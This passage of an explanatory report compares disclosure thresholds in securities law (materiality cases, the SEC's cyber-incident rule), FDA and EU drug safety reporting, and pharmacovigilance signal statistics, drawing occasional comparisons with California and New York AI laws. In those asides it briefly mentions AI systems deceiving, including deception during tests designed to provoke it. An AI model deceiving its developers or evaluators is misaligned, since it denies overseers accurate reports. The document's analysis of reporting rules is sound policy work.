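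To apply the test, a company judges whether adding the fact to what investors already know would significantly change the picture. A fact is material if a shareholder would have given it real weight, even if the shareholder would still have voted the same way. The test is objective, so neither the managers' opinion of the fact nor the worries of one unusually nervous investor determines whether it is material.

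In TSC's own case, materiality depended heavily on what investors already knew. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that another National executive chaired its executive committee. But it had prominently disclosed National's 34% stake, the five nominees and the jobs they held at National, so a reader already knew that National had influence over TSC. The Court declined to hold that the missing titles were material as a matter of law, even when it considered them together with a second omission about National's control.

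A footnote in the opinion is more relevant to early warnings. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote there that the statement would have been materially misleading if it had left out the 34% stake and the five nominees, whether or not National really controlled TSC. Evidence for a conclusion can therefore be material before anyone has established that conclusion. California's deception clause for AI developers requires stronger evidence, because it applies only if the incident demonstrates increased catastrophic risk.

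### Weighing probability against magnitude

The total mix is easiest to judge when the fact is certain, but in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) the U.S. Supreme Court had to apply the test to talks about a merger that might never have happened. Combustion Engineering began discussing a merger with Basic in September 1976. Over the next two years, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of anything that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold after the first denial sued, saying that the denials had kept the price down.

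Basic argued for a bright line, a fixed rule that applies without weighing the circumstances. Under its rule, merger talks would become material only when the two sides agreed in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and followed a 1968 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, in balancing the probability of an event against its magnitude for the company as a whole.

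For a merger, the evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between the principals. Magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the two companies and the premium over the market price. The Court endorsed an earlier judge's observation that being bought out in a merger is the most important event that can happen to a small company, because the company ceases to exist. Talks about such a merger can therefore become material while they are still quite likely to fail.

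Suppose a company learns that it has a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $5 billion. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $100 million:

0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million

A 2% chance of losing $5 billion in a lawsuit has the same expected value as a certain loss of $100 million, but investors would not treat the two alike. For a company worth $10 billion, the certain loss is 1% of its value, whereas losing the lawsuit would take half. Losing the lawsuit could bankrupt a company worth $4 billion. For a company worth $500 billion, even the full $5 billion is only 1% of its value, and most shareholders would probably not care much about a 2% chance of losing it.

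The probability is usually a guess as well. If the company's lawyers would accept anything from 0.5% to 10%, the expected loss runs from $25 million to $500 million, and the figure they choose decides whether the risk is material. Materiality also depends on what investors already believe. A 2% risk adds little to the total mix if the company has described the lawsuit in detail, but a lot if it has told everyone that the dispute is over.

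The U.S. Supreme Court wrote of "balancing" a risk's probability and magnitude, and gave no number above which a risk becomes material. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* summarises the test as probability multiplied by magnitude, which is useful shorthand. The Court itself quoted an advisory committee that had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, that materiality could not be translated into a numerical formula. The Court did not decide whether Basic's talks had been material, and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider under the new standard.

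### Why a 5% rule is not enough

Accountants commonly treated an error as immaterial if it changed a figure in a company's accounts by less than 5%. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained that some companies were exploiting this rule of thumb. According to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, he said they deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then excused them as too small to matter.

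Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (SEC, 1999) sets out the SEC staff's view of how companies and auditors should judge whether an error in a financial statement is material. They may start with a percentage, but they must also look at the circumstances of the error. The staff warned that relying exclusively on a percentage has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law" (quoted by the law firm Akin Gump).

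The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small misstatement material. The misstatement may hide a change in the trend of earnings, turn a loss into a profit, or conceal that the company missed analysts' forecasts. It may also make the company appear to comply with a regulation or the terms of a loan, increase the managers' bonuses, or conceal an unlawful transaction. An error in a figure that can be measured precisely, such as cash, is also harder to excuse than an error in an estimate, such as the life of a machine.

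Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $100 million, and it earns $99 million but reports $101 million. The error is only about 2% of earnings, but it makes the company appear to have beaten a forecast it missed, and investors who trade on forecasts would want to know. Similarly, a $50,000 bribe recorded as a consulting fee is tiny compared with a profit of $1 billion, but it can matter to investors if it exposes the company to prosecution or the loss of a large contract.

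According to the bulletin, intent does not make a misstatement material, but it may be significant evidence that the misstatement is material. Managers who disguise a figure presumably expect someone to react to it. But people also hide things out of embarrassment or habit, so concealment does not always indicate that a fact is material.

A deliberate misstatement can break the law even if it is immaterial, because companies must keep books that reflect their transactions in reasonable detail. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert* explains that the SEC can enforce this duty without proving materiality. The factors that help decide whether a misstatement breaches the duty include how significant it is, what correcting it would cost and how clear the accounting guidance was.

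The bulletin also tells companies to judge misstatements both individually and together. Errors can offset each other when they are judged only together. If a company overstates its revenue and its costs by $10 million each, its profit is correct, but investors are misled about how much it sells. A company could also split a large error into small ones if each were judged only individually. Ten unrelated overstatements of 1% each may look harmless on separate lines of the accounts but still inflate profit substantially.

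Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a company overstates the value of an asset by an extra $1 million every year for five years. Each year's profit is wrong by $1 million, but by the fifth year the balance sheet is wrong by $5 million. In a later bulletin, Staff Accounting Bulletin 108 of 2006, the SEC's staff told companies to test both figures. Before that, a company could test only the current year's error, which might never be large enough to require correction.

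Aggregation works well for accounting errors because they are all measured in dollars, so a company can add overstated profit to understated cost. The method is harder to apply to events that have no common unit, and the SEC cautioned that the bulletin was not definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. The bulletin's broader advice to look beyond percentages has lasted. *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (Thomson Reuters, 2024) reports that experts at a 2024 meeting of the SEC's investor advisory committee thought the guidance had fared well, though one of them was Lynn Turner, the bulletin's architect.

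### When a company may stay silent

A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, unless the company has a duty to speak. Basic could have answered questions about a merger with "no comment", but it exposed itself to liability by issuing denials. The Court added that a false denial does not make a trivial fact material, so an investor has to prove materiality as well as a misleading statement.

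The Court distinguished silence from deception more sharply in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that would take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for the high-sulphur type. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public reports. In February 2018 it announced that demand for its storage had fallen, partly because of a decline in the high-sulphur market, and its share price dropped about 41%.

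Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie committed fraud by leaving the limit out, because a separate SEC rule required companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their business. The Court unanimously held that such a "pure omission" cannot support a private claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. That part prohibits false statements and half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave something out. For example, a company tells a half-truth if it says demand for its storage is secure while knowing that a new regulation will remove much of that demand, but it makes a pure omission if it says nothing about its storage customers.

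Companies must still discuss known trends after the ruling. The SEC can enforce that duty, and another statute lets investors sue over required facts missing from the documents a company files when it sells new shares. But materiality only tests which facts matter, so a disclosure law also needs separate provisions that create a duty to disclose those facts and a penalty for failing to do so.

### The four-day clock for cyberattacks

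In 2023, the SEC added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to tell investors about important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 requires companies to disclose any cybersecurity incident they determine to be material, including its nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The requirement took effect in December 2023 for most companies and in June 2024 for smaller ones.

A company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. For example, a company that detects an intruder on Monday 1 June and concludes on Friday 12 June that the intrusion is material must file by Thursday 18 June. If the four days ran from detection, the report would be due on Friday 5 June, a week before the company reached that conclusion.

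As under New York's AI law, a company can gain time by putting off the decision. *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* describes how early disclosure may reveal weaknesses the company has yet to fix, attract further attacks and alarm customers, which gives the company a reason to delay. The SEC's 2023 release adopting the rule gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or rewriting internal procedures to extend the deadline for assessing an incident. Those examples are fairly blatant, and it would be harder to prove that an ordinary investigation took a week too long.

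If some of the required information is missing when the company files, it must say so and amend the report later. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* explains that the amendment has its own four-day limit. The company may withhold technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. It can delay the whole report only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

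The rule counts related intrusions together because its definition of an incident includes "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". Suppose one attacker breaks into a company ten times over three months, and each intrusion costs $2 million. The company might reasonably call $2 million immaterial, but if the intrusions are related, it has to judge whether the full $20 million is material. California's AI law, by contrast, requires catastrophic harm to arise from a "single incident".

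The SEC's 2022 draft rule would have required companies to disclose a series of previously undisclosed, individually immaterial incidents once they became material in the aggregate. Companies objected that they would have to track and compare every small intrusion indefinitely. The final rule covers only related events, which reduces the work but requires someone to notice that the events are related.

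Companies still find the wording unclear. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking and securities trade groups ask the SEC to strike the phrase about a series because they do not know whether it covers similar attacks by different people, or events more than a year apart. The 2023 release partly answers them with two examples, one in which the same attacker makes many small, continuous attacks and another in which several attackers exploit the same weakness. But it sets no maximum interval between related events, so the question about timing remains open.

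### What companies have filed

The early filings were fast. Debevoise (2024), a law firm, found that in the first 100 days companies filed an average of 5.45 business days after detecting an incident. Eight of them, over 70% of the sample, filed within four business days of detection, although the clock starts only when a company finds the incident material. The sample was tiny and included only companies that had filed, so it missed any that were still deliberating or had wrongly decided not to disclose. The figures are therefore decent evidence of haste, but they do little to show that late disclosure was rare.

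Some companies reported incidents before determining that they were material. Microsoft detected an attack by Russian state hackers on 12 January 2024 and filed under Item 1.05 a week later. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether a material effect on its finances was likely. Other companies filed similar reports. In May 2024 the director of the SEC's corporation finance division responded that Item 1.05 was only for material incidents, and that using it for others could confuse investors. Companies could report other incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary disclosures that has no deadline.

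ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC cybersecurity rules* counts 80 cybersecurity filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05. According to SIFMA, filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025, and companies had made about 50 filings under Item 8.01 since the director's statement.

The trade groups, whose members would benefit from repeal, take this as proof that Item 1.05 is unnecessary. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that companies moved immaterial incidents to Item 8.01, where the SEC wanted them. Some companies may instead be using Item 8.01 to avoid admitting that an incident is material. The counts show only which heading each company chose, so distinguishing these explanations would require an independent review of the incidents.

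There is better evidence that companies' filings are vague than that they are late. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) cites a report by BreachRx, which sells incident-response software, that only 48% of the filings gave specific details of the company's response procedures. This measures only one kind of vagueness, and the rule lets companies withhold some of those details. An interviewee told IT Brew that companies were judging materiality qualitatively and filing to avoid accusations of non-disclosure, which would explain why many reported an incident without describing a material impact.

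Investors seem to learn something from the reports. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that share prices fell on average around Item 1.05 filings from 2023 to 2025. Smaller companies' shares tended to fall further, but there was no evident difference by sector or by beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. The result for small companies is what we would expect under *Basic*, since the same attack is a larger event for a smaller business. The study does not show that companies disclosed the right incidents, because it has no comparable group of incidents that companies did not disclose.

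The banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) notes that their arguments match concerns two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, had already expressed. The groups repeated the request in April 2026. They argue that publicity during an attack helps other attackers, that criminals threaten to report victims to the SEC unless they pay, and that a company can be sued if an early statement proves wrong. They would rather report confidentially to regulators first, and publicly once they are more certain of the facts.

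The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, sympathizes with the general complaint. He began a review of disclosure rules in January 2026, saying that investors face an "avalanche of immaterial information", and he has declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks. But Item 1.05 appears to have remained in force, unchanged, in early December 2026. The disclosure reform the SEC (2026) proposed in November concerned executive pay, and Equibles' *What Companies Tell Investors After a Cyberattack*, published on 1 December, still treats filings under the item as current.

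### Vagueness, bright lines and hindsight

The usual complaint about materiality is that nobody can be sure in advance whether a fact is material. In *TSC*, the appeals court and the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about whether an omission was plainly material. National had offered TSC's shareholders a package that included warrants, or rights to buy shares later at a set price. The warrants were trading at $5.25, but an investment bank had privately valued them at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%, and held that omitting the bank's valuation was plainly material. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen on news of the deal, and that the premium over the earlier price was 14% even at the lower warrant value. The Supreme Court would not call 14% insubstantial and left the question for trial.

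A company must decide what to disclose without waiting for a trial, so it may disclose too much or hire lawyers to justify disclosing too little. The bright-line rule proposed in *Basic* would have avoided this problem, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three arguments for it. The first was that news of tentative merger talks would mislead investors, but the Court thought investors could understand that mergers often collapse. The second was that negotiators need secrecy, which may be a reason to delay disclosure but does not affect whether the talks matter to someone selling shares. The third was that a fixed rule is easier to follow. The Court agreed, but did not consider this a good enough reason to exclude important facts.

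The Court objected that any rule making one fact decisive will catch some unimportant cases and miss some important ones. Under Basic's proposed rule, a company could have lied about nearly finished negotiations as long as one point of price remained open. As Levitt complained about accounting, people who know where the line is can also arrange to stay just below it. The Court held to its position in 2011, when it refused to require statistical significance in a case about reports of harm from a cold remedy, as WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects "Bright-Line" Materiality Rule in Securities Cases* describes.

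These reasons are persuasive for a court that will eventually have all the evidence, but less so for a reporting deadline of a few days, when a company has little evidence and a wrong guess can be expensive. The SEC's rule is meant to accommodate both situations by keeping materiality flexible and fixing only how long a company has to report after it decides that a fact is material.

The other main difficulty is hindsight. A company must judge an event with what it knows at the time, but regulators and investors usually challenge that judgement after the worst has happened, when the early evidence looks much clearer. The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company, shows how an argument that a company should have connected separate warning signs can fail because it relies on hindsight. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's Orion product. Two customers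 reported suspicious activity involving Orion in 2020, a US government office in the spring and the security company Palo Alto Networks in October. SolarWinds investigated both reports without finding the cause, and discovered the malicious code that December.

The SEC argued that the company should have revised its warnings to investors after those two incidents. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed that claim and most of the others, finding that the SEC's criticisms of how SolarWinds had reported the hack relied on hindsight and speculation. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Item 1.05 was not yet in force at the time of the events, and its wording about related occurrences might not have changed the result, because in October 2020 SolarWinds had not established what connected the two incidents.

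## Which drug side effects must be reported at once?

Under securities law, a company judges each event against everything investors already know, whereas drug companies start with something closer to a checklist. When a company learns that someone fell ill after taking its drug, it checks how serious the outcome was and whether the drug's reference document already lists that illness. If the drug is still in trials, the company also looks for evidence that the drug was the cause. The answers determine whether the company must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within days or can wait for a routine report.

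### Serious, unexpected and suspected

The US rule for drugs in trials is 21 CFR 312.32, which eCFR's *IND safety reporting* reproduces. It applies to the trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug. To decide what to report, the sponsor starts with adverse events, meaning any medical problems associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A participant who has a stroke a week after taking a pill has had an adverse event, even if the stroke would have happened anyway.

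An event is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, or a birth defect. It can also be serious if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of those outcomes, as with a severe narrowing of the airways treated in an emergency room. An event is "life-threatening" only if the patient was actually at immediate risk of death, so a mild allergic reaction does not qualify just because a more severe one could have been fatal. If either the sponsor or the investigator (the doctor running the trial at a particular site) considers an event serious, the sponsor must treat it as serious.

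An event is unexpected if the investigator's brochure does not list it, or lists it only in a milder or more general form. The brochure summarises what is known about the drug for the trial's doctors. If it mentions only hepatitis, a case of hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected because it is more severe. If it lists only strokes, inflammation of the brain's blood vessels is unexpected because it is more specific.

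A reaction therefore counts as unexpected if the brochure doesn't list it, even if doctors anticipated it. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), draft guidance on the rule, gives the example of ACE inhibitors, blood-pressure drugs that can cause angioedema, a swelling beneath the skin. Doctors testing a new ACE inhibitor would know of this danger, but angioedema would still count as unexpected until the brochure listed it as a reaction to that particular drug.

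Heart attacks in a trial of elderly people are also unexpected if the brochure does not list them, although some are bound to occur. The FDA calls such events "anticipated", and reserves "expected" for reactions that the drug is known or suspected to cause. It advises sponsors not to list events that the drug probably did not cause, because they could dilute the brochure's useful warnings. Listing them would also let a sponsor treat more events as expected and report fewer of them.

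The brochure gives the sponsor a written baseline, which California's AI law lacks when it asks whether an incident demonstrates "materially increased" risk.

A reaction is suspected if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, which the rule defines as evidence suggesting a causal relationship. The sponsor needs more evidence than the fact that the illness followed the dose, but it does not need proof. According to the FDA, this is usually the hardest of the three criteria to judge.

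### Three routes to a report

The rule gives three examples of sufficient evidence, and they differ mainly in how often the event happens without the drug.

One case is enough to require a report if the event is uncommon and known to be strongly associated with drugs. An example is Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin and mucous membranes blister and peel. Suppose such a condition normally affects two people in a million each year. Among 1,000 participants followed for a year, the sponsor would expect 0.002 cases without the drug, so even one case is strong evidence that the drug caused it.

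One or more cases may be enough to require a report if the event is uncommon in the people taking the drug and drugs do not commonly cause it. The rule's example is a ruptured tendon. This injury is rare in young adults, but sport sometimes causes it, so the FDA notes that a sponsor will often need more than one case. A single case can be persuasive if the event closely follows a dose or recurs when the patient takes the drug again.

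Events that are common in the study population require an aggregate analysis, which compares how often they occur with and without the drug. Suppose 1,000 elderly participants take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and 32 people in the drug group have heart attacks, compared with 20 in the placebo group. The 12 extra heart attacks might be evidence that the drug raises the risk, though any one heart attack alone would be weak evidence.

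If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, so the result would miss the usual standard for statistical significance. The FDA warns that waiting for significance may unduly delay a report when other evidence suggests the drug is the cause. That evidence could include more heart attacks at higher doses, a similar excess in other trials, or a plausible biological mechanism. Whether to report remains a judgement, and the FDA says that if it disagrees with a sponsor's decision, it will focus on the sponsor's process and reasoning.

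The table applies the criteria to an imaginary trial of an arthritis drug in people over 65. The brochure lists hepatitis and nothing else.

| Event | Serious? | Unexpected? | Suspected? | What the sponsor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rash | No | Yes | Possibly | Leaves it for routine reporting |
| Hospital stay for hepatitis | Yes | No | Yes | Sends no urgent report unless the rate rises |
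| Heart attack | Yes | Yes | Not from one case | Compares rates between the groups |
| Hospital stay for Stevens-Johnson syndrome, with no immediate risk of death | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reports within 15 days |
| Fatal hepatic necrosis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reports within 7 days |

As the hepatitis row shows, a sponsor may have to report a reaction even if the brochure already lists it. The eCFR text requires a report if a serious suspected reaction occurs more often than the brochure or trial protocol states and the difference is clinically important. If the brochure gives a rate of one case of serious hepatitis per 1,000 patients and the trial is seeing four per 1,000, the sponsor may have to report the increase. Sponsors must also report findings from other studies, or from animal or laboratory tests, that suggest a significant risk to people.

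With each urgent report, the sponsor must identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new case in light of them. This makes the duty to look for connections explicit, whereas in the SolarWinds case the SEC argued only afterwards that the company should have connected two warnings. The sponsor must still recognise that two cases are similar. Standard medical terms make this easier, because two doctors may describe the same heart attack in different words.

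The rule ordinarily exempts outcomes that a trial is designed to measure from urgent reporting. In a trial that compares survival, for example, the sponsor does not ordinarily send an urgent report of each death. But it must report a death if there is evidence that the drug caused it, such as when a patient dies of an allergic reaction after the first dose. California's AI law also exempts deception during tests designed to provoke it, but that exemption has no similar exception.

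### When the clock starts

A sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of determining that the information qualifies. If an unexpected suspected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has seven days from when it first receives the information. For example, if a sponsor learns of a case on 1 June and decides on 20 June that it qualifies, the report is ordinarily due by 5 July. If the patient died, it was due by 8 June.

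A slow decision postpones the ordinary deadline, as it does under New York's AI law. The sponsor must review safety information "promptly", but the rule doesn't set a number of days. The seven-day deadline removes most of the advantage of delay when delay is most dangerous.

### Drugs already on the market

Once the FDA has approved a drug, an adverse event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it. The company must report every event that is both serious and unexpected within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, whether the event happened in the United States or abroad (21 CFR 314.80, eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*).

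For most of these reports, the company does not need evidence that the drug caused the side effect. Only when the case comes from a study conducted after approval does the company need to find a reasonable possibility that it did. This may be because a doctor who writes to a drug company unprompted usually suspects the drug already, whereas researchers in a study record every illness.

The company covers most other events in periodic reports, which it sends to the FDA every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. Each report contains an analysis of the period, a list of any actions the company has taken, such as changing the label, and an individual record of each serious but expected event and each minor one. The FDA can therefore learn of a mild headache, but months later than it would learn of an unexpected liver failure. AI developers in California don't send the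 state comparable reports on incidents below the threshold; they send only summaries of their own risk assessments.

The individual records include details that help establish causation, such as whether the problem stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient resumed it. After an urgent report, the company must investigate promptly and send any new information within another 15 days. If the company fails to keep records or make reports, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug.

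Both US rules also provide that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. This partly addresses Hoefer's concern about candid reports, though a plaintiff could still use the facts in them.

### Where European rules differ

In US trials, the sponsor decides whether the drug may have caused an event. If the investigator suspects the drug but the sponsor finds no evidence that it caused the event, the FDA advises against sending an urgent report. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which follows the international guideline ICH E2A, suspicion by either the investigator or the sponsor is enough. The sponsor may record its disagreement but cannot overrule the investigator. *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting*, a summary by the consultancy Prometrika, attributes the US approach to the sponsor's access to more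 data, since the sponsor generally runs the drug's global safety database. An investigator knows the patient better but may have seen only one case.

The EU's deadlines for trials are also seven and 15 days, but both run from when the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction.

For marketed drugs, EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires companies to report all serious suspected reactions within 15 days, and non-serious ones that occur in the EU within 90 days. Neither deadline depends on whether the reaction was "unexpected". European regulators therefore receive new cases of a serious reaction already on the label sooner than the FDA does, but they have more urgent reports to process.

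### Most urgent trial reports were uninformative

The FDA had long complained that sponsors sent it urgent reports about events their drugs had probably not caused. In 2010 it adopted its current reporting rule for trials, partly to stop this. Several years later, FDA officials examined the rule's results in Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues' *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016).

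From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's cancer-drug office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year, or about 48 a day. FDA officials examined a random sample of 160 reports from 2015 and judged only 22 of them, or 14%, informative. According to Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, 54% of the sampled reports described expected events, meaning those already listed in the drug's reference document. Only 38 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those concerned anticipated events, such as complications of the patient's cancer, which a single case can seldom link to a drug. The number of reports had also risen slightly since the 2010 rule, which the FDA had intended to reduce it.

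A sample of 160 is small, but sampling error alone would put the informative share between about 9% and 20%, so the main finding is secure for that office. It may not hold for other kinds of drug, because cancer patients are often very ill and have many medical crises that their treatment did not cause. The audit also covered only reports that sponsors sent, so it measured false alarms but could not find dangers that sponsors failed to report.

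The officials judged that 122 of the 160 reports did not meet the rule's criteria. Any trigger for rare dangers will produce many false alarms, but most of these came from sponsors reporting far more than the law required, even after the FDA had clarified it. Jonathan Jarow, who led the audit, said that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

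Jarow and colleagues blamed the excess reports on differences between countries' rules, the risk of liability, and unclear thresholds for aggregate reports. A company that runs the same trial in Europe and the United States may find it simplest to send every report to both. Liability probably adds to the excess because withholding a report that later proves important could cost a sponsor far more than sending an unnecessary one. An AI developer may instead have an incentive to withhold a report if it would expose a failure that nobody else would have discovered.

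Unnecessary reports also take up the time of people outside the FDA. Sponsors must send each urgent report to every participating investigator. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, tells investigators to forward every report to the ethics board that oversees their trial, even if they think it is irrelevant to their own study.

The FDA responded with more guidance and better software but did not change the criteria. It now takes urgent reports of individual cases as structured electronic data. Meredith Chuk, an FDA official who co-wrote the audit, expected this to make real signals easier to detect and uninformative reports easier to identify, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*.

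The agency issued its current guidance, which is not binding, in December 2025. In a passage quoted in *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025), the agency tells sponsors to make sure an event is serious, unexpected and suspected before they report it. It also recommends a safety surveillance plan, under which the sponsor regularly reviews events that it can interpret only in groups.

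That review can conflict with the design of a trial. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes don't affect the results. Sponsors can usually unblind one patient with a suspicious reaction without much harm to the trial, and if that patient was taking a placebo, there is nothing to report. Comparing whole groups reveals much more of the blinded information. According to the notice announcing FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025), the agency revised its recommended methods to reduce the need for unblinding, and added advice for rare diseases and small programmes, where there may be too few events to compare. The 2016 audit came too early to show whether any of this has reduced unnecessary reports.

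## How do drug regulators find a danger in reports that each prove little?

Once a drug is on the market, doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of harm it may have caused. A single report usually proves little, so regulators pool the reports and look for patterns. They also set deadlines for reporting single cases. The EU's drug regulator, the European Medicines Agency, held 31.3 million reports on 17.9 million cases in its EudraVigilance database at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

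The main statistical method is disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about others. A larger share is a statistical flag. It becomes a signal only when someone judges that the possible link between the drug and the harm deserves investigation. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) asks researchers to distinguish flags from signals.

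### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 600 reports about a new drug, and 12 of them describe liver failure. It also holds 200,000 reports about all other drugs, and 1,000 of those describe liver failure. These figures can be arranged in a two-by-two table.

| | Liver failure | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |
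| Total | 1,012 | 199,588 | 200,600 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of the new drug's reports that describe liver failure by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = (12 / 600) ÷ (1,000 / 200,000) = 2% ÷ 0.5% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. It divides the reports of liver failure by the reports of everything else in each row, then divides one result by the other:

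ROR = (12 / 588) ÷ (1,000 / 199,000) = 4.06

The two ratios are close because liver failure makes up a small share of the reports in both rows. They differ more when a harm is common. If liver failure made up half of one drug's reports and a quarter of the reports for the other drugs, the PRR would be 2 and the ROR would be 3.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports to expect if the drug and the harm had nothing to do with each other. Liver failure accounts for 1,012 of the 200,600 reports in the whole database, so 600 reports chosen at random should include about three:

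Expected reports = 600 × 1,012 / 200,600 = 3.03

The IC compares the 12 observed reports with the 3.03 expected, after adding 0.5 to each, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂ [(12 + 0.5) / (3.03 + 0.5)] = log₂ 3.54 ≈ 1.8

An IC of zero means that the harm appears as often as expected, and each extra point means a doubling. An IC of 1.8 therefore means that the harm appears about three and a half times as often as expected.

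Analysts also calculate how much chance could have affected each figure. The 95% confidence interval for the PRR in this example runs from about 2.3 to 7.0. The lower limit of the IC is about 0.85, using the approximation in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*. Both lower limits are above the values that indicate no association (1 for the PRR, 0 for the IC), so chance alone is a poor explanation for the 12 reports.

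The table contains only reports and leaves out patients who took the drug and stayed well, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that people who take the drug are four times as likely to suffer liver failure. Cutroneo and colleagues review studies that found only weak to moderate correlations between disproportionality measures and the risks that epidemiological studies later estimated.

### Why tiny counts need shrinkage

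The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when the expected number is close to zero. Suppose a drug has 20 reports, and a rare blood disorder appears in 100 of the database's 200,000 reports. The expected number of reports that mention both is 0.01. If one arrives, the observed count is 100 times the expected one, which looks much more alarming than the liver failure example but is based on a single patient.

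Chance produces many such results in a large database. Among 100,000 combinations of a drug and a harm, each with an expected count of 0.01, about 1,000 would have at least one report by luck alone, and each of those would have a ratio of 100 or more.

Shrinkage pulls these extreme values towards "no association", most strongly where there is least data. The added 0.5 in the IC formula does this. It makes little difference to a count of 100, but it is 50 times as large as an expected count of 0.01.

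| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | IC with 0.5 added | Lower limit of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The first and last rows have the same raw ratio. After shrinkage, the single report is no longer flagged, because the lower limit of its IC is below zero, but the hundred reports still give a very strong flag. Three reports are enough for a flag when the expected number is 0.01, which is reasonable because three reports of the same combination would hardly ever occur by chance.

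Another method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, adjusts each ratio by an amount that depends on the spread of ratios across the whole database. The usual threshold is a lower limit of at least 2 for the adjusted ratio.

Shrinkage can hide a real danger, because the first report of one looks the same as a fluke. The European Medicines Agency therefore keeps a list of "designated medical events", conditions usually caused by drugs. Under its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), assessors should look at reports of these events regardless of the statistics. The US rule for trials follows similar reasoning, and one case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome can be enough to require an urgent report.

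### Choosing a threshold

A widely used threshold comes from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001). It flags a combination of drug and harm if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated. A cutoff of 4 is slightly stricter than 3.84, the cutoff for the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.

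The liver failure example passes easily, with a chi-squared of about 24. Three cases among 150 reports would give the same PRR of 4.0 but only just pass, with a chi-squared of 4.1.

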